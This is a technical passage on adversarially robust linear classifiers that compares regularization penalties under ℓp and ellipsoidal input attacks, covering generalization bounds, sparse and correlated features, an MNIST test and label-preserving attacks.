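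Vilucchio and colleagues' theorem for ℓp attacks covers true weights of this kind, and their appendix includes the formula for sparse binary weights. Their plots vary the attack, the penalty and the sample ratio, but not the sparsity of w⋆.

### Ellipsoidal attacks

For ellipsoidal attacks, the rule recommends the penalty wᵀVw, which shrinks a weight more if the attacker can move its feature further. Vilucchio and colleagues tested it on two blocks of equal size. Both blocks have variance 1 and the same average squared true weight, but a perturbation of the second block counts 2.5 times as much toward the squared size of the attack, so the first block's entry in V is 2.5 times the second's.

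The paper compares the penalty wᵀVw with the squared length of w and with wᵀV⁻¹w, which penalizes the wrong block. At ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, wᵀVw gives the lowest robust error, and its lead grows with ε. In the paper's notation, V is the inverse of the matrix that measures perturbations.

The linear loss gives the same order. The errors in the table are for α = 0.1, attack entries that average 1, and a λ large enough for the penalty to dominate.

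| Penalty | Robust error, ε = 0.1 | Robust error, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| wᵀVw | 46.1% | 52.8% |
| squared length | 46.2% | 54.3% |
| wᵀV⁻¹w | 47.4% | 56.6% |

In an ablation, Vilucchio and colleagues raised the ratio between the blocks to 5 and tried nine penalty matrices at ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.001. The robust error fell steadily as they moved from the wrong matrix to V.

All of these comparisons give the two blocks the same variance and the same average squared true weight. The linear loss makes it possible to work out the best quadratic penalty without this restriction, because its m̂ and q̂ do not depend on the penalty. Let σⱼ be the variance of direction j, vⱼ its attack entry and tⱼ its average squared true weight. The best total shrinkage is

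Hⱼ ∝ (bσⱼ + cvⱼ)·(1 + N/(σⱼtⱼ)), with N = π(ρ + τ²)/(2α).

Here b and c again set the relative weight of alignment and exposure, and the penalty has to supply the part of Hⱼ that the attack term P̂vⱼ does not. The formula follows from maximizing alignment at fixed exposure, as in the derivation of the best direction for known w⋆, except that the variances now include sampling noise.

The first factor contains the dual norm. The second depends on how much direction j contributes to the true score, and it disappears only if data are plentiful or σⱼtⱼ is the same in every direction. When data are scarce, the second factor can dominate. A direction that is only weakly related to the labels needs strong shrinkage even if the attacker can barely move it, because its trained weight is almost all noise.

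Suppose the block that is easier to perturb also accounts for 95% of the variance of the true score. At α = 1 and ε = 0.2, with the same attack entries as before, the squared-length penalty, which ignores the attack's shape, gives a robust error of 37.6%. The dual-norm penalty wᵀVw does worse, at 43.9%, because it shrinks the informative block. Penalizing the other block five times as heavily as the informative one gives 34.6%.

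### The argument from generalization bounds

Vilucchio and colleagues also argue for the dual norm with a bound that does not assume Gaussian data. The steps are as follows, with scores written as w·x without the factor 1/√d.

1. A penalty keeps the weights within a class, such as all w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the class satisfies

   robust error ≤ T + 2R + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

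T is the share of training examples whose margin after the attack is at most 1. R is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its attacked scores can match random labels.

2. The attack lowers each margin by ε‖w‖∗, so R splits into a term for ordinary training and a term for the attack:

   R ≤ standard term + (ε/(2√n))·(largest ‖w‖∗ in the class).

3. The class should be just large enough to contain w⋆. For a quadratic penalty wᵀRw with entries rⱼ, the largest value of √(wᵀVw) in this class is √(w⋆ᵀRw⋆)·√(maxⱼ vⱼ/rⱼ).

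4. This is never smaller than √(w⋆ᵀVw⋆), and it is equal for every w⋆ only if R is proportional to V. So the dual norm minimizes the attack term.

With attack entries 4 and 1 and w⋆ = (2, 3), the attack term is proportional to 5 for the dual norm and to 2√13, or 7.2, for the squared length. (The printed definition of T uses the predicted sign in place of the score. As the sign is never greater than 1, T would then always be 100%.)

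The steps are correct, but they minimize only one term of the bound. In this example, the standard term is larger for the dual norm (5.6 against 5.1 for inputs of typical length). The sum is smaller for the dual norm only when ε exceeds about 0.44. T also changes with the penalty, and the class has to contain w⋆ even though w⋆ is usually not the best classifier under attack.

The bounds are also not close to the true error at the sample ratios in question, so a penalty with a lower bound may still have a higher error. Suppose the labels are noiseless, there is no attack, and the weights have length W along w⋆. Inputs have length about √d, so 2R is 2W/√α, while T is 2Φ(1/W) − 1. Their sum drops below 100% for some W only when α is above about 35, but the comparisons of penalties use α up to 1. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may not be numerically tight and use them as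 a qualitative guide.

### What the bounds predict for sparse and dense data

*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) points out that the size of the class also depends on the penalty, which the simplest form of the argument ignores. The paper evaluates the bounds for ℓ∞ attacks, assuming some w⋆ correctly labels every point and its neighbourhood. The table omits constants and a common factor 1/√n. Entries of w⋆ and x have ordinary size, ε is the unscaled budget per feature, and a sparse vector has k nonzero entries.

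| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 class | ℓ2 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
| sparse | dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| dense | sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| sparse | sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

The ℓ1 class, whose norm is dual to the ℓ∞ attack norm, has a clearly smaller bound than the ℓ2 class in the second row, and a smaller bound in the last row once ε is large enough. In the third row the ℓ2 class has the smaller bound, even under attack. This makes sense because a classifier that uses few features gets no information from an input in which those features are zero.

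Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions with coordinate descent, which favours weights with a small ℓ1 norm, and gradient descent, which favours a small ℓ2 norm. When the inputs were sparse and the true weights dense, coordinate descent had no advantage, as predicted. When the true weights were sparse and the inputs dense, coordinate descent generalized better without an attack, and its advantage grew under attack.

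The prediction failed when both were dense. The bounds imply that the two methods should perform about equally under attack, with a slight edge for ℓ2. In the simulations with few training examples, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent, although the methods were similar without an attack. This case is the closest to the Gaussian model, where the exact equations also favour ℓ1 under strong attacks and scarce data.

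They also found that the penalty does not always matter more as the attack grows. For separable data, training without a penalty approximately minimizes a sum of the optimizer's norm and the dual norm, and the dual norm's share grows with ε. At the largest ε for which the data are still robustly separable, every optimizer norm gives the same classifier. The advantage of coordinate descent therefore first grew with ε and then shrank.

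### Correlated features under ℓ∞ attacks

All the exact comparisons of penalties use an identity data covariance, including the block comparison, which varies only the attack and the penalty. For ℓ∞ attacks, equations exist for the following cases.

| Covariance | Penalties in the equations | Comparison of penalties |
|---|---|---|
| identity | any sum over weights | ℓr norms, r from 1 to 3 |
| diagonal, unequal variances | squared length (Taheri and colleagues) | none |
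| correlated features | squared length, if a certain limit exists (Taheri and colleagues) | none |

To see which way correlation shifts the result, suppose the features come in groups of g identical copies, which is an extreme case. The classifier's score depends only on the sum of the weights in each group, and the smallest ℓ1 norm for a given sum is its absolute value. The problem is therefore equivalent to one with d/g independent features. With fewer features, the sample ratio rises to gα. The rescaled budget falls to ε/√g, since the attacker still moves each feature by the same amount.

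The larger α and the smaller ε both move the problem away from the regime where ℓ1 gives the lowest robust error. In the linear-loss example with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the ℓ1 penalty lowered the robust error by 7.5 points. With groups of ten copies, the equivalent problem has α = 1 and ε = 0.16, and the gain is only about 0.1 points. Real features are rarely identical, and partially correlated features may behave differently, especially if w⋆ gives opposite signs to features that vary together.

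### Digits 0 and 1

Vilucchio and colleagues checked the ℓ∞ result on MNIST by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s at several sample sizes. The images had 784 pixels scaled between 0 and 1, and the attack budgets were ε = 1 and ε = 2. An unscaled budget of 1 would let the attacker erase any image, so these must be rescaled budgets, equivalent to changes of about 0.04 and 0.07 per pixel. The ℓ1 penalty gave the lowest robust error at both budgets.

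Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the test goes beyond the cases that the equations cover. But the task is so easy that all the plotted errors are around 1% or lower on 1,000 test images, and the penalties differ by only a few images. Vilucchio and colleagues also fixed λ at 0.001 for every penalty. The same λ gives a different amount of regularization with |w| than with w², so the test does not separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength.

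### Attacks that preserve the label

All these comparisons use the ordinary robust error. In their paper on label-preserving attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues also consider a restricted attacker, who must leave the true score w⋆·x unchanged. They recommend the dual-norm penalty here too, because the dual norm of w times the attack budget is an upper bound on how far this attacker can change the model's score w·x.

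Lowering the dual norm, which is only an upper bound on the reach, need not lower the reach, which is zero at w = w⋆ however large the dual norm. Consider an ℓ∞ attack with identity covariance and Gaussian true weights. Starting from w = w⋆, thresholding each weight by one standard deviation, as an ℓ1 penalty would, lowers the ordinary exposure from 0.80 to 0.43 but raises the exposure to the restricted attacker from 0 to 0.39. With plentiful data, the dual-norm penalty therefore makes the classifier more vulnerable to attacks that preserve the label.

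When data is scarce, the trained weights are far from w⋆, and subtracting a multiple of w⋆ barely changes their dual norm. The two attackers then have almost the same reach, so sparsity should help against both. Vilucchio and colleagues note that sparse classifiers can behave differently from dense ones here, because the reach depends on the classifier's weights on features the labels do not use. But their exact results for trained classifiers use independent features and a squared-length penalty, so they do not compare penalties for this attacker.
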